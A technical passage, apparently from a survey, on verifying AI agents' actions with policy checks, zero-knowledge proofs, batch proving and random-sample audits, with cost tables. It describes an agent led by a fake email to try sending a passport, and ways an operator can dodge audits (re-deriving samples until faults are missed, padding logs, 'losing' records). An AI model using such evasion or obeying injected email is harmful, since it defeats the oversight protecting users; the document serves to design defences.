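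The agent also can't act while the policy engine is offline. Longer-lasting permissions would let the agent keep working through short outages, but they would also remain usable after the operator had withdrawn the underlying rule. Because the rules are secret, an agent that receives a refusal can't tell whether the rule is harsh or the engine misapplied a fair one. An operator can show the rules to an auditor, who can check them against the published hash.

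### Proofs of the agent's own program

Proving what the agent's software did takes much longer than proving one rule, even when the proof excludes the language model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. The system proves that the right person is operating the agent, that the agent's settings match a registered version, and that its program handled each conversation turn correctly.

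The face comparison that identifies the operator takes 9 milliseconds to run and 15 seconds to prove on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. The settings check takes another 31 seconds to prove. Each turn of the agent takes 15 to 19 milliseconds to run and 38 to 40 seconds to prove. Proving a turn therefore takes 2,000 to 2,600 times as long as running it, compared with about 50 times for Solberg's model proofs. A virtual machine's proof has to cover general processor instructions and can't use the shortcuts that make matrix multiplication fast to prove. Each turn's proof also verifies the previous proof, so that nobody can reorder or remove turns.

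Verification takes less than a tenth of a second, but a 40-second wait is too long before most payments. The proofs of the operator and the settings could be made once, at the start of a session. The later proofs also grow by about 250 KB per turn, so at that rate the proof for a 100-turn session would be about 25 MB.

The language model runs on a remote server, outside the proof. Lin and colleagues show that its reply came from the provider by using zkTLS, a technique for proving that data arrived over an encrypted connection from a particular server. The user still has to trust the provider to have run the advertised model. Zhou also points out that the agent's registered identity depends on its program code, so the identity doesn't change when the agent discovers new tools while running.

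### Calls that carry their own proof

Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts can limit an agent's total spending, whereas a limit on each payment would not stop it from paying 480 euros twenty times. Before a tool call runs, a sandbox called the Airlock uses the contract and a description of what the tool can do to work out what the agent must prove. In the travel example, a first booking uses 900 euros of the 2,000-euro budget. The proof for the next booking must take that into account and hold whatever the hotel's system replies.

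The Airlock can check an action without assessing the agent's reasons for it. In one scene, the agent receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with a request to send a passport to an unfamiliar address, and tries to do so. The Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't on the approved list, without having to identify the email as an attack.

An ordinary policy check would be enough for a simple budget. Proofs become more useful when a rule is too complicated for software to decide on the spot, because the agent has to find the argument and the Airlock only has to check it. The parties must trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. If a description leaves out a booking fee, the agent can overspend its budget even with a correct proof. Finding a proof may also take so long that the agent misses its chance to act. Ciliberto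 and colleagues say the time needed to find and check proofs still has to be measured.

The published timings come from different machines and support only a rough comparison. For the service with 10,000 actions a day, they give:

| Check | Source | Delay per action | Machine time per day | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the tool list | Zhou | 0.1 ms | 1 second | issuer of the certificate |
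| Signed decision and log entry | *Proof of Execution* | 2.7 ms | 27 seconds | gateway and recorder |
| Comparison with receipts | Basu | 12 ms | 2 minutes | runtime |
| Proof of a spending limit | Gopalakrishna | about 14 ms | 2.4 minutes | author of the rule |
| Proof of one agent turn | Lin and colleagues | about 39 s | 4.5 days | model provider |

### When a correct check passes a bad action

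Basu objects to proofs of a model's computation because a model can compute a falsehood correctly. Proofs that an agent followed its rules have a similar problem. ERC-8354 warns that "zero knowledge proves execution, not judgment", and notes that an operator whose policy allows everything can still produce valid proofs. So can an operator whose program misinterprets the rules, as long as it is the program they registered.

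A rule check doesn't depend on the model being right. In one of Gopalakrishna's tests, an agent with a limit of 10 million dollars could not get a proof for an order of 12.5 million. The result would have been the same whether the agent was mistaken, hijacked or dishonest. But the check covers only what its rules specify. A limit of 500 euros and a list of approved accounts don't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice or paying for goods that never arrived. The operator could add rules against both, using a list of paid invoices and a record of deliveries.

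The disagreement therefore depends on whether someone can describe the harm in advance, as a rule about data available before the action. This is often possible for payments, permissions and recipients, but much harder for judgements about text, such as Gopalakrishna's example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. Checking such rules before each action can thus prevent many of an agent's worst mistakes when it moves money, but few when it gives medical advice.

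Even people who agree on the rules can write them badly. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Bookings for different dates could satisfy the contract and leave the traveller with a useless trip. They suggest that a separate AI system could look for such cases and show them to the parties before they sign, but they haven't tested this.

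### True proofs about false inputs

Gopalakrishna considers the source of the data a bigger limitation than the cost of proving. A range proof covers only the committed number, so an agent could commit to 480 euros, prove that this is below the limit and then ask the bank to transfer 4,800. ERC-8354 prevents this switch because the guard computes the hash from the action it is about to carry out. The guard still can't tell whether the invoice was for 480 euros or whether account 9 belongs to the supplier.

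One solution is to let the system that holds the data make the proof, so the agent never handles the number. Alternatively, the system could sign the data before passing it on, or an attested program could fetch the data itself. Some enclaves have no network connection of their own and depend on the surrounding computer, which could alter the data on the way. Gopalakrishna therefore requires an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The surrounding computer can then delay or block the data but can't read or change it.

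This gap is easy to overlook in Binding Agent ID's face comparison. The proof establishes that two lists of numbers, one from the camera and one from the stored settings, are sufficiently similar. As Lin and colleagues write the statement, it would also be true if someone with access to the device submitted the stored list twice. Ruling that out requires a trustworthy camera, even with a better proof.

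Even the right source can supply wrong data. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded the accounts department to add account 7 to the approved list and record it as the supplier's. The database will then sign the false details, the proof will verify, and the bank will pay the fraudster.

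## Proving many actions in one batch

A rule check can show that a payment was allowed, but not which model requested it. Showing that requires a proof of the model's computation, which in Sable's case arrives a minute and a half after the decision. An operator who accepts this delay can collect several actions and prove them together. The batch proof still covers every action, and it takes less work per action than proving each one separately.

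### What the actions share

All the day's actions use the same weights, which make up most of the entries in the large matrix product described earlier. If the prover runs four separate sumchecks of this product, it reads the weights four times and goes over about 650 million entries in total. It can instead stack the four texts into one matrix with 16,384 rows and run a single sumcheck over about 225 million entries.

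The actions in a batch also share the lookup table and the final opening of the commitments, but the work for each token doesn't shrink. Solberg counts 431 billion lookups for four texts of 4,096 tokens, four times as many as for one.

The prover has to keep the texts apart, or one customer's payment would depend on another customer's invoice. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, do this with a mask that lets each token be compared only with itself and earlier tokens of the same request. For two requests, a and b, with two tokens each, the mask allows the comparisons marked 1:

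```
      a1  a2  b1  b2
a1     1   .   .   .
a2     1   1   .   .
b1     .   .   1   .
b2     .   .   1   1
```

Separate texts also take less time to prove than one long text of the same total length. A single text of 16,384 tokens needs about four times as many comparisons as four texts of 4,096 tokens each, and Sable takes 397.5 seconds to prove the single text, compared with 253.1 seconds for the four.

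### Fixed and variable costs

A simple model of the cost of proving n actions together is

C(n) = F + n·v,

where F is the time for the shared work and v is the time that each further action adds. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for one text and 253.1 for four, so

```
v = (253.1 − 92.5) / 3 = 53.5 seconds
F = 92.5 − 53.5        = 39.0 seconds
```

The time per action is v + F/n. It falls from 92.5 seconds for a single action to 63.3 seconds in a batch of four, a saving of 32%. Larger batches would bring it closer to 53.5 seconds but never below that, so the saving can't exceed 42%.

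Any two measurements fit a straight line, so these numbers illustrate the model but don't confirm it. Part of F is GPU overhead rather than shared cryptography. With only one text, Sable's GPU spends some of its time on thousands of small steps that take equally long whatever their size, and it sits idle between others. Better software could remove some of that time, which would make single proofs faster and reduce the advantage of batches.

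Memory also limits batch size. Four texts take up 63.5 GiB of the GPU's 96 GB, and Solberg found that eight don't fit. An operator with this GPU therefore can't get much closer to the 42% limit.

The same calculation gives very different results for other models and provers:

| Prover and model | One alone | Batch | F | v | Limit on saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 4 in 253.1 s | 39.0 s | 53.5 s | 42% |
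| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 121.8 s | 4 in 485.7 s | 0.5 s | 121.3 s | under 1% |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s | 4 in 181.9 s | 52.3 s | 32.4 s | 62% |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 s | 24 in 223 s | 51.7 s | 7.1 s | 88% |
| Lim and Yong's prototype, TinyLlama | about 99 s | 12 in 181.9 s | 91 s | 7.6 s | 92% |

FlashProve's time for a single request comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method that happens to share its name with the model. The time for one TinyLlama request follows from Lim and Yong's statement that twelve separate proofs took 6.5 times as long as the batch.

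Batching saves the most when a model has many weights and each request has few tokens. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, and FlashProve's requests are only 1,024 tokens long. TinyLlama has only 1.1 billion weights, but Lim and Yong's requests were so short that doubling them from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Savings for an agent that reads long prompts should be closer to Sable's. Lim and Yong's prototype also proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation, and all twelve requests share the same choice, so a fault in a skipped part goes undetected for the whole batch.

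Even those savings aren't certain. Qwen3-32B is about as large as Qwen2.5-32B, yet proving four texts together saved almost nothing. Its recorded GPU commands no longer fitted in memory, but Solberg calculates that this explains little of the difference. The three test runs took between 462 and 512 seconds, and Solberg did not find out why.

### The effect on the daily bill

For the service with 10,000 actions a day, batches of four reduce the cost of a proof from 6.4 to 4.4 cents. The daily bill falls from about $640 to $440, and the work needs 7.3 GPUs running around the clock instead of 10.7. Even if memory were unlimited and the fit held, the bill would be about $370 a day.

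Batching saves the auditor proportionally more than the operator. A proof for four texts is 239 MiB, or about 60 MiB per action instead of 134.8. Checking it takes 26.8 seconds, or 6.7 per action instead of 18.8. Over a day, the auditor would download about 630 GB instead of 1.4 TB and need about 19 hours on one processor core instead of 52.

Customers wait longer for a batched proof. At one action every 8.6 seconds, four actions take 26 seconds to arrive, and the proof that covers the first payment is ready about 280 seconds after the decision, three times as long as before. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so anyone who checks the batch also needs the prompts of the other three actions. The operator could keep those prompts from strangers by batching each customer's actions separately, or by giving the proofs only to an auditor who is allowed to see everything.

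A batch proof also covers either all of its actions or none. If the operator answered one of the four requests with a different model, it can't make a valid proof for the batch. It has to start again with only the other three.

### One proof for a whole session

Batching also avoids repeated work when an agent takes several steps in the same conversation, as agents often do. Suppose an agent handles an invoice in four steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the transcript. The model processes the earlier text again at each step, so four separate proofs would cover 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, a total of 10,000. A single proof of the finished transcript would cover 4,000.

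*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut. In a language model of this kind, the prediction at each position depends only on the text before it, so one pass over the finished transcript reproduces every choice the model made, and the prover can check them all together. The rounding rules in *zkAgent* depend on the weights and never on the text. If they depended on, say, the largest value in the text, a token from the last step could change how the first step was rounded, and the pass would no longer match the original run.

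The transcript also contains tool replies, which the model didn't compute. Wang and colleagues attach a smaller proof to each reply, using either zkTLS or a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and end up with one proof for the whole run.

For a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, proving took about 205 seconds, or 0.40 seconds per token, and verification took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that this is 767 times faster than zkGPT, an earlier prover for the same model. But GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters. At the same speed per token, proving 4,096 tokens would take 27 minutes, while Sable takes 92.5 seconds for a model about 260 times as large. This comparison is only rough because the two systems prove different things.

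Wang and colleagues also proved a run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds. The abstract doesn't name the model behind that run, so the figure is no evidence that a 32-billion-parameter agent's run could be proved as quickly. The shortcut also helps only with steps that share a history, so it doesn't help with payments by unrelated customers, which have no common transcript to prove.

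### Proofs about other proofs

The second, shorter proof that Solberg plans to add uses recursion. A verifier is a program, so a prover can prove that the verifier accepted the first proof. The customer then doesn't have to download the first one.

Solberg estimates that the first recursive layer would add about 10% to Sable's proving time. Most of Sable's design work on recursion has gone into reducing the verifier's computation, because the new proof has to cover it. For a text of 4,096 tokens, changes to the proof format reduced the verifier's hashing from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million, which would take about 5.5 seconds to prove. The 10% is an estimate because the remaining arithmetic and the zero-knowledge layers do not exist yet.

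Recursion works well with batches because the recursive layer has less checking to cover. Checking one proof for four texts takes 6.8 million hash steps, compared with 16.9 million for four separate proofs.

The same technique can combine many proofs into one, which is called aggregation. The operator could combine its 2,500 batch proofs for one day in pairs, then pair the resulting 1,250 proofs, and so on, reaching a single proof after 12 rounds. That proof could show that every action under a published Merkle root has a valid proof, and a customer would need only it and a path of 14 hashes to confirm that a payment was included. The soundness errors add up, but 2,500 times Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³ is still less than one in 10²⁷. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursive composition to a version of the DeepSeek language model and obtains a final proof of constant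 size.

None of this lowers the cost of the 2,500 proofs in the bottom layer. The operator still spends about 440 dollars a day on them, plus the cost of the recursive layers. The savings go to whoever has to store, transfer or check the proofs.

### When checking the proof is not the main cost

Those savings matter most on a blockchain, where every computer in the network repeats the check and the user pays for it. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a payment system in which the savings were smaller than expected. The system builds on x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a request to a web service.

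The agent authorises a payment and gets its answer immediately, while a contract on the blockchain holds the money in escrow. The provider then proves that a particular model produced the answer. The contract checks the proof and releases the money in the same transaction. If no valid proof arrives before the deadline, the agent can take the money back.

On a test network, opening the escrow and settling one payment used about 970,000 gas, the unit in which such blockchains charge for computation. Verifying several proofs together made verification cost less than opening the escrow, which still moved money into the contract and wrote new records for each request. Letting one deposit fund many requests therefore saved more than further work on the proofs would have. With shared deposits and batches of eight proofs, the cost fell by about 84%, to roughly 155,000 gas per request.

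The author took these measurements on their own design, and they apply to small models. Proofs took 2 to 22 seconds, and the author puts the practical limit on ordinary hardware in the low tens of millions of parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, making the proof would probably cost far more than any step on the blockchain. Proofs cost 4.4 cents per action in Sable's batches, compared with about 1.8 cents for an entire unbatched settlement in the x402 test.

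### Proving an evaluation once

Even a complete set of proofs for the day's actions doesn't show whether the model handles invoices well. An operator can address this with a separate proof, made once for each version of the model, that the committed weights reached a certain score on a test.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea, which earlier papers had mentioned only briefly, into a general method. The provider runs its secret model on a public test set and proves each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so the provider can't use a different model for the hard questions.

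The provider can publish the proofs in several ways. Bundling them all takes the least computation and lets others look for problems that the overall score doesn't show, such as a face recognition system that does worse on some groups of people. But it also reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. An aggregation step can check the proofs and combine the answers in one proof, but this takes more computation and still reveals the answers. A more specialised version calculates the score inside the proof and publishes only the score.

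In 2024 this was practical only for very small models. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one answer from a simple image classifier, but 2,781 seconds for one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Sable is much faster. Solberg's test on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, used 1,319 prompts with 1.75 million tokens in total and allowed up to 256 tokens per answer. If Sable's batch speed per token also held for these shorter texts, proving the whole test would take at most about nine GPU-hours and cost 22 dollars. That is about a twentieth of what the example service would pay for one day of batched action proofs.

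Action proofs are still needed despite the low price, because an evaluation proof doesn't show which model handled a later payment. South and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, because a provider could evaluate a carefully trained model and then serve another. A later action is tied to the evaluation only if it has its own proof containing the same hash of the model's weights.

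South and colleagues propose that the provider return each answer immediately and prove it later, which they call "predict, then prove". The later proof shows that the provider has the evaluated model and that this model gives the recorded answer, but it can't show that the provider was running that model when it returned the answer. This limitation hardly matters to a customer who cares only about the answer.

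The link also depends on how many requests a commitment can serve. Each FlashProve commitment serves only a limited number, after which the provider needs a new one and must show that it contains the evaluated weights. *FlashProve-Next* proposes a commitment that has no such limit and is opened inside the proof of every response.

The evaluation has to cover the version the operator serves. Sable's integer version solved slightly fewer GSM8K problems than the 16-bit original, so a proof of the original's score would not apply to the integer version. An agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions and tools. If the operator changes the instructions after the test, the weights and their hash stay the same, but the score may no longer apply.

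With secret weights, outsiders also can't confirm that a commitment belongs to the advertised model. For the x402 design, three independent parties rebuilt the published model and obtained the same key for checking its proofs, but nobody can do that without the weights. The design's author concludes that for secret models, behaviour has to be tested instead, with a benchmark run through the same committed computation. An evaluation proof does this, although a provider could still train a model to do well on a known test and then serve that same model. If a customer becomes suspicious, the provider can prove the results of a new test on the same weights, at roughly the cost of the first.

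## Auditing a random sample of actions

To find out what the agent did with last Tuesday's invoices, an auditor has to examine its real actions, though not necessarily all 10,000, because a new test of the model can't show what happened. Financial auditors have long relied on samples. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items in a class of transactions to judge the class.

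Auditing a random sample of 459 actions gives a 99% chance of catching an operator who breaks a rule in one action out of a hundred. A full Sable proof for each of the 459 would cost the operator about $29 a day instead of $640, but the operator would still have to serve the integer model for every request. The 99% figure holds only if the operator can't predict or influence which actions are sampled, and that depends on the order of the steps.

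### Commit first, draw later

1. The runtime commits to each action as it happens.
2. At midnight, the operator sends the auditor the Merkle root of the day's log and the number of entries. This closes the day.
3. The auditor publishes a random number. Alternatively, both parties use a public beacon, a service that releases a fresh random number at fixed times.
4. Both parties compute the sample. They hash the root, the random number and a counter, divide the result by 10,000 and take the remainder as the position of an entry. They then raise the counter by one for the next draw, and skip any position that comes up twice.
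5. The operator opens the selected records before a deadline, each with its path of 14 hashes.
6. The auditor checks each record, using a proof or a cheaper method.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this procedure to fine-tuning models, and its guarantee holds only if the faulty records are final before the random number exists. An operator who learns the number before midnight can rearrange the log until the sample misses every faulty record.

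Lim and Yong point out two less obvious loopholes. An operator could register several versions of the log before the beacon's release and later present the one whose sample suits it best, or it could choose among past beacon values. The auditor therefore has to accept exactly one root per day, and the contract has to name the beacon and its release time in advance. A late or failed submission must not give the operator a new draw.

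The operator might also claim to have lost a record that it doesn't want to open. In one of Zhao's examples, a server loses an hour of its log of permissions during a storage migration, and the verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable", because a missing record doesn't prove a violation. If the contract had no penalty for missing records, an operator could avoid the penalty for a bad payment by claiming to have lost its record. The contract should therefore treat a missing record as a breach in its own right, with a penalty at least as high as the one for a bad payment.

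An operator can also cheat by padding the log. Suppose 100 of the log's 10,000 entries are bad payments, and the operator adds 90,000 harmless entries for actions that never happened. The share of bad payments falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that 459 random draws include at least one of them falls from 99% to 37%.

### Actions missing from the log

Nobody can sample an action that the runtime never recorded. Similarly, according to an earlier version of the PCAOB standard, asking a company's customers to confirm the debts in its books doesn't reveal debts that the books leave out.

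The auditor therefore also needs the bank's own list of payments. Zhao recommends comparing it with the log in both directions to find omissions (payments without a log entry) and padding (log entries without a payment). Comparing 10,000 payment numbers takes a computer almost no time, so the auditor can check the whole day's payments instead of a sample.

A mismatch doesn't always show that the agent left an action out of its log. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. A person could have sent the fourth from the same account, so the auditor can't blame the agent without a record of which program sent it. Giving the agent its own credentials would help. For actions inside the operator's own systems, such as changing a database record, there may be no second list to compare with the log.

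In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor knows that an action took place because the auditor requested it. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and the provider returns each answer with a commitment to the scores from which the model chose its tokens. The auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving the commitment. Auditing the invoice service this way would require test invoices that the operator can't distinguish from real ones, because otherwise the results wouldn't be evidence of how the operator treats other customers. The agent would pay real money into accounts that the auditor controls.

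### How many draws it takes

Suppose a share f of the day's actions breaks the rule. One random draw misses the bad actions with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, 459 draws are the fewest that bring P to 99%. An auditor who never draws the same action twice does slightly better. The exact probability, which *ReplayAudit* uses, is

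P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where N is the number of actions, k the number of bad ones, and C(N, n) the number of ways to choose n items from N. With 100 bad actions among 10,000, 448 draws are enough.

The first formula doesn't contain N, so 459 draws would also be enough for a service with ten million actions a day. For a given share of bad actions, the chance of finding one depends on the number of draws, not the percentage sampled. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a computation with 1,000 parts, 100 of them bad, in which a 1% sample (ten parts) has about a 65% chance of finding a fault. With 10,000 parts and the same share of bad ones, a 1% sample would be 100 parts and would find a fault more than 99.99% of the time.

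For the example service, the exact formula gives these chances of catching at least one bad action:

| Bad actions that day | 100 audited | 459 audited | 2,000 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |

The auditor catches a single bad action only with probability n/N, the audit rate. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated behaviour than isolated acts. An operator who serves a cheaper model all day will almost certainly be caught, while a single fraudulent payment escapes about 19 times out of 20. If the same fraud happens once a day, the chance that the auditor has caught it reaches 50% after 15 days and 99% after a little over three months, when it has happened about a hundred times.

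Finding no bad actions in the sample doesn't show that there were none that day. If 0.65% of the day's actions were bad, a random sample of 459 would miss all of them one time in 20.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action they examine. The earlier PCAOB standard calls the failure to do so a nonsampling risk, and notes that it remains even if the auditor examines every item. If 1% of payments are bad and a check detects only four out of five of them, each draw has a 0.8% chance of revealing a bad payment, and the auditor needs 574 draws instead of 459.

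### Weighting the sample by risk

The auditor can catch some isolated bad actions by sampling certain kinds of action at a higher rate than others. Suppose 100 of the day's payments exceed 5,000 euros. The auditor checks all of them and spreads the remaining 359 draws over the other 9,900 actions. A single bad large payment is now certain to be caught, while the chance of catching a single bad small action falls only from 4.6% to 3.6%.

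An operator who knows the threshold can split a payment of 10,000 euros into 20 payments of 500. The auditor can counter this by sampling euros instead of payments. If the day's payments add up to a million euros, the auditor picks 459 of those euros at random and checks the payments they belong to. A fraudulent payment of 10,000 euros makes up 1% of the total, so the auditor has a 99% chance of catching it, whether or not it is split. A single bad payment of 480 euros has about a 20% chance of being checked. Messages and changed records have no value in euros, so the auditor needs to sample them separately.

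Separate samples also keep a small but important group from being under-sampled when it is part of a large one. *FlashProve-Next* samples random parts of a model's computation, weighted by how much compute they take. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the compute. A provider could therefore generate the whole reply with a model that needs less compute, and only about 5% of the sampling pool would be wrong. To address this, the design draws a separate sample from the reply.

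Heavier checking in one place leaves gaps elsewhere. *Trusting What You Cannot See* claims near-certain detection for most attacks on the parts that an auditor targets, but an attacker who knows the targets can go around them. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which first selects layers of a model with unequal probabilities and then spot-checks values within them, includes a formula for this. If the auditor selects a layer with probability p, and a share ρ of its values is wrong, k checks find an error there with probability at least

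p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

More checks within the layer can't raise this above p. Similarly, an auditor that checks refunds on a random half of all days will, on average, miss half of the bad days, however thoroughly it checks the days it selects. Every kind of action should have some chance of being selected.

### When the operator derives its own sample

Instead of waiting for a beacon or an auditor, an operator could use the Fiat–Shamir transform again, computing the random number as a hash of its own root, and start on the proofs at once. Anyone could later recompute the sample.

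However, the operator sees the sample before sending anything. If the sample includes a bad payment, the operator can change the random number inside one commitment, recompute that entry's path, and get a new root with a new sample. With 100 bad payments and 459 draws, it would need about 112 attempts on average to get a sample with no bad payments, which takes a computer far less than a second.

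Lim and Yong measured this attack on a GPT-2 computation with 25 parts available for sampling. They falsified a value, which made two of the parts invalid. A sample of ten parts should catch this 65% of the time. In 200 trials, an attacker who could retry always escaped detection, needing three attempts on average and 16 at most. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds. When the random number arrived only after the commitment, the attacker escaped detection in 34% of cases, close to the expected 35%.

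More draws can make up for retries. Each attempt succeeds with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Q times as large. To keep it below a target error e, the operator's sample must satisfy

Q(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ e, or n ≥ ln(Q/e) / −ln(1 − f).

For a bad share of 1% and a target error of 1%, this gives:

| Attempts the attacker can afford | Draws needed |
|---|---|
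| 1 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1,146 |
| 1 million | 1,833 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 4,873 |

Each doubling of the attempts adds only 69 draws. *FlashProve-Next* can make a very cautious assumption because it looks for much larger faults. It allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and a target error of 2⁻⁴⁰, and needs 105 draws from each group to detect a bad share of 50%, or 691 to detect one of 10%. A second mode uses an outside random number and weaker targets, and needs 51 and 336 draws respectively.

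An operator that chooses its audit sample by hashing can hide a single bad action by retrying until the sample misses it. Even if it audits 9,000 of its 10,000 actions, each attempt has a one in ten chance of missing the bad action, so it needs about ten attempts on average. Detecting rare violations therefore requires randomness from a source the operator doesn't control.

The inequality also covers only the choice of the sample. The proofs for the sampled actions may use hashes to derive further random numbers, as Sable's do. *FlashProve-Next* warns that an attacker can then accept an unlucky sample and use all remaining attempts on a later step. Its analysis therefore requires that a false claim have only a tiny chance of surviving each step, and multiplies the largest of these chances by Q.

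### When cheating doesn't pay

An audit can prevent a violation without catching it, if the operator expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. Let g be the operator's gain from a violation that nobody notices, L its loss if the auditor catches it and takes back the gain, and q the audit rate. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − q)g − qL ≤ 0, or q ≥ g / (g + L).

Suppose the operator could divert the 480 euros to itself and would owe a penalty of 10,000 euros if the auditor found out. Deterring this requires an audit rate of 480 / 10,480, or 4.58%. With 459 audits a day the rate is 4.59%, so the penalty is just large enough. Diverting two payments would be worse for the operator than diverting one, as long as the auditor takes back both gains after catching either. A single diversion is therefore the hardest to deter, and it is also the hardest for sampling to find.

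If the operator keeps the 480 euros even when caught, the threshold rises to g/L, or 4.8%. Lim and Yong use this version and multiply the audit rate by the chance that an audit finds the fault. In their test on a model with 70 billion parameters, the proof covered three random parts out of 161, so the penalty would have to be at least 54 times the gain if the auditor checked every request, and 537 times if it checked one in ten. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also allows for inspections that fail to catch a violator. If audits recognise only 80% of diverted payments, the service needs an audit rate of 5.7%, or 573 audits a day.

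So far the audit rate has been fixed, but auditors have incentives too. If the operator always complies, every audit wastes money, so the auditor is tempted to stop. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium both sides act at random, and *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) shows that the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violator. If an audit costs 5 euros and a catch is worth 500 to the auditor, the operator cheats 1% of the time. Raising the operator's penalty doesn't change this rate, because the auditor responds by auditing less.

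The auditor can escape this by committing to its audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits and publicly commits to a random schedule. The other side then obeys the rules while any visits remain, but can cheat freely once it has counted the last one. With one visit in seven days and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the paper's formula sets the chance of a visit at 1/8 on the first day, 1/7 on the second if none has happened yet, and so on. The visit then has a 75% chance of coming before the last day, which leaves an operator who waited for it at least one unwatched day.

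Drawing the sample after midnight prevents this within a day, because the operator has finished all its actions before it learns anything about the draw. The problem returns if the auditor has a fixed number of audit days per month and the operator can count them.

### Who responds to the penalty

A penalty deters only if the auditor can collect it. If the operator is a small company with a deposit of 100,000 euros and nothing else to lose, an audit rate of 4.59% deters cheating that gains up to about 4,800 euros. Cheating for more than that would be profitable on average. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that a single detection destroys trust permanently, so audits deter more strongly than their probability alone would. That argument holds for a company that depends on repeat customers who hear about the audit, but not for one that can reopen under another name.

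The gain from cheating must also have a known limit. An operator who swaps in a cheaper model can save at most about 13 dollars a day, because that is what the real model costs to run. If the agent can move any amount of money, the gain has no known limit unless a spending limit caps each payment.

Finally, a penalty deters cheating only if the party that decides whether to cheat cares about it. Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, distinguish a rational adversary, which wants the highest payoff, from a worst-case adversary, which may cause any damage regardless of what it loses. They consider a rational adversary a realistic assumption where participants earn money for accepted work and sometimes lose money for rejected work. A company that sells an agent's services under contract fits this description fairly well, but a saboteur on its staff does not.

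The inequality doesn't apply to the agent, because a fine doesn't change the model's weights and the agent has no money to lose. The operator could mention the audits in the agent's standing instructions, and this might change what the model writes. But the inequality can't predict the effect, because nobody can say what g and L are for a model.

Sometimes it describes neither of them. If a forged invoice tricks the agent into paying account 8, the operator is fined for a payment that benefits the forger. If the agent misreads an amount, nobody has decided to cheat. Sampling still measures how often such errors happen, and fines still give the operator a reason to prevent them. If the agent makes ten wrong payments a day, the auditor checks 4.59% of payments and the fine is 10,000 euros for each wrong payment found, the operator can expect to pay 4,590 euros a day in fines. A filter that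 stopped all ten for 500 euros a day would therefore be well worth buying.

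## How an auditor checks a sampled action without a full proof

An auditor who has the weights can check the sampled actions by rerunning the ordinary model on the same prompts and comparing the results. Full proofs of those actions would still require the operator to use the less accurate integer model.

The repeat takes less work than the original run because the auditor can check the whole finished reply in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput gain at three to five times. If each action takes the 1.06 seconds that SGLang needs for 4,096 tokens, the whole sample takes one GPU about eight minutes and costs about 34 cents.

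### Why two honest runs can differ

The auditor's numbers may not match those of an honest operator, because floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that hardware and software each determine part of this order. The chip's design fixes the order inside a GPU's matrix units, so it can differ between generations of GPU. Above that level, the software splits each sum according to the shape of the data, which changes with the batch size.

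Software updates can change the split too. Upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's intermediate values by 1% to 5% on the same type of GPU. Chips and software libraries also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials and sines. In mixture-of-experts models, experts can have limited capacity, so which experts process a token may depend on the other requests in the batch.

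These differences are usually tiny, but they can grow. *Signed but Steerable*, a paper on models that turn text into lists of numbers, reports that repeating a run unchanged gave identical results, while changing the batch size shifted 32-bit results by about 0.0000001. The shift was up to 0.03 with one kind of 8-bit rounding, whose scale depends on the other inputs in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the language model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

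An auditor can deal with this by tolerating small differences, or by recording enough about the original run to remove them.

### Comparing tokens

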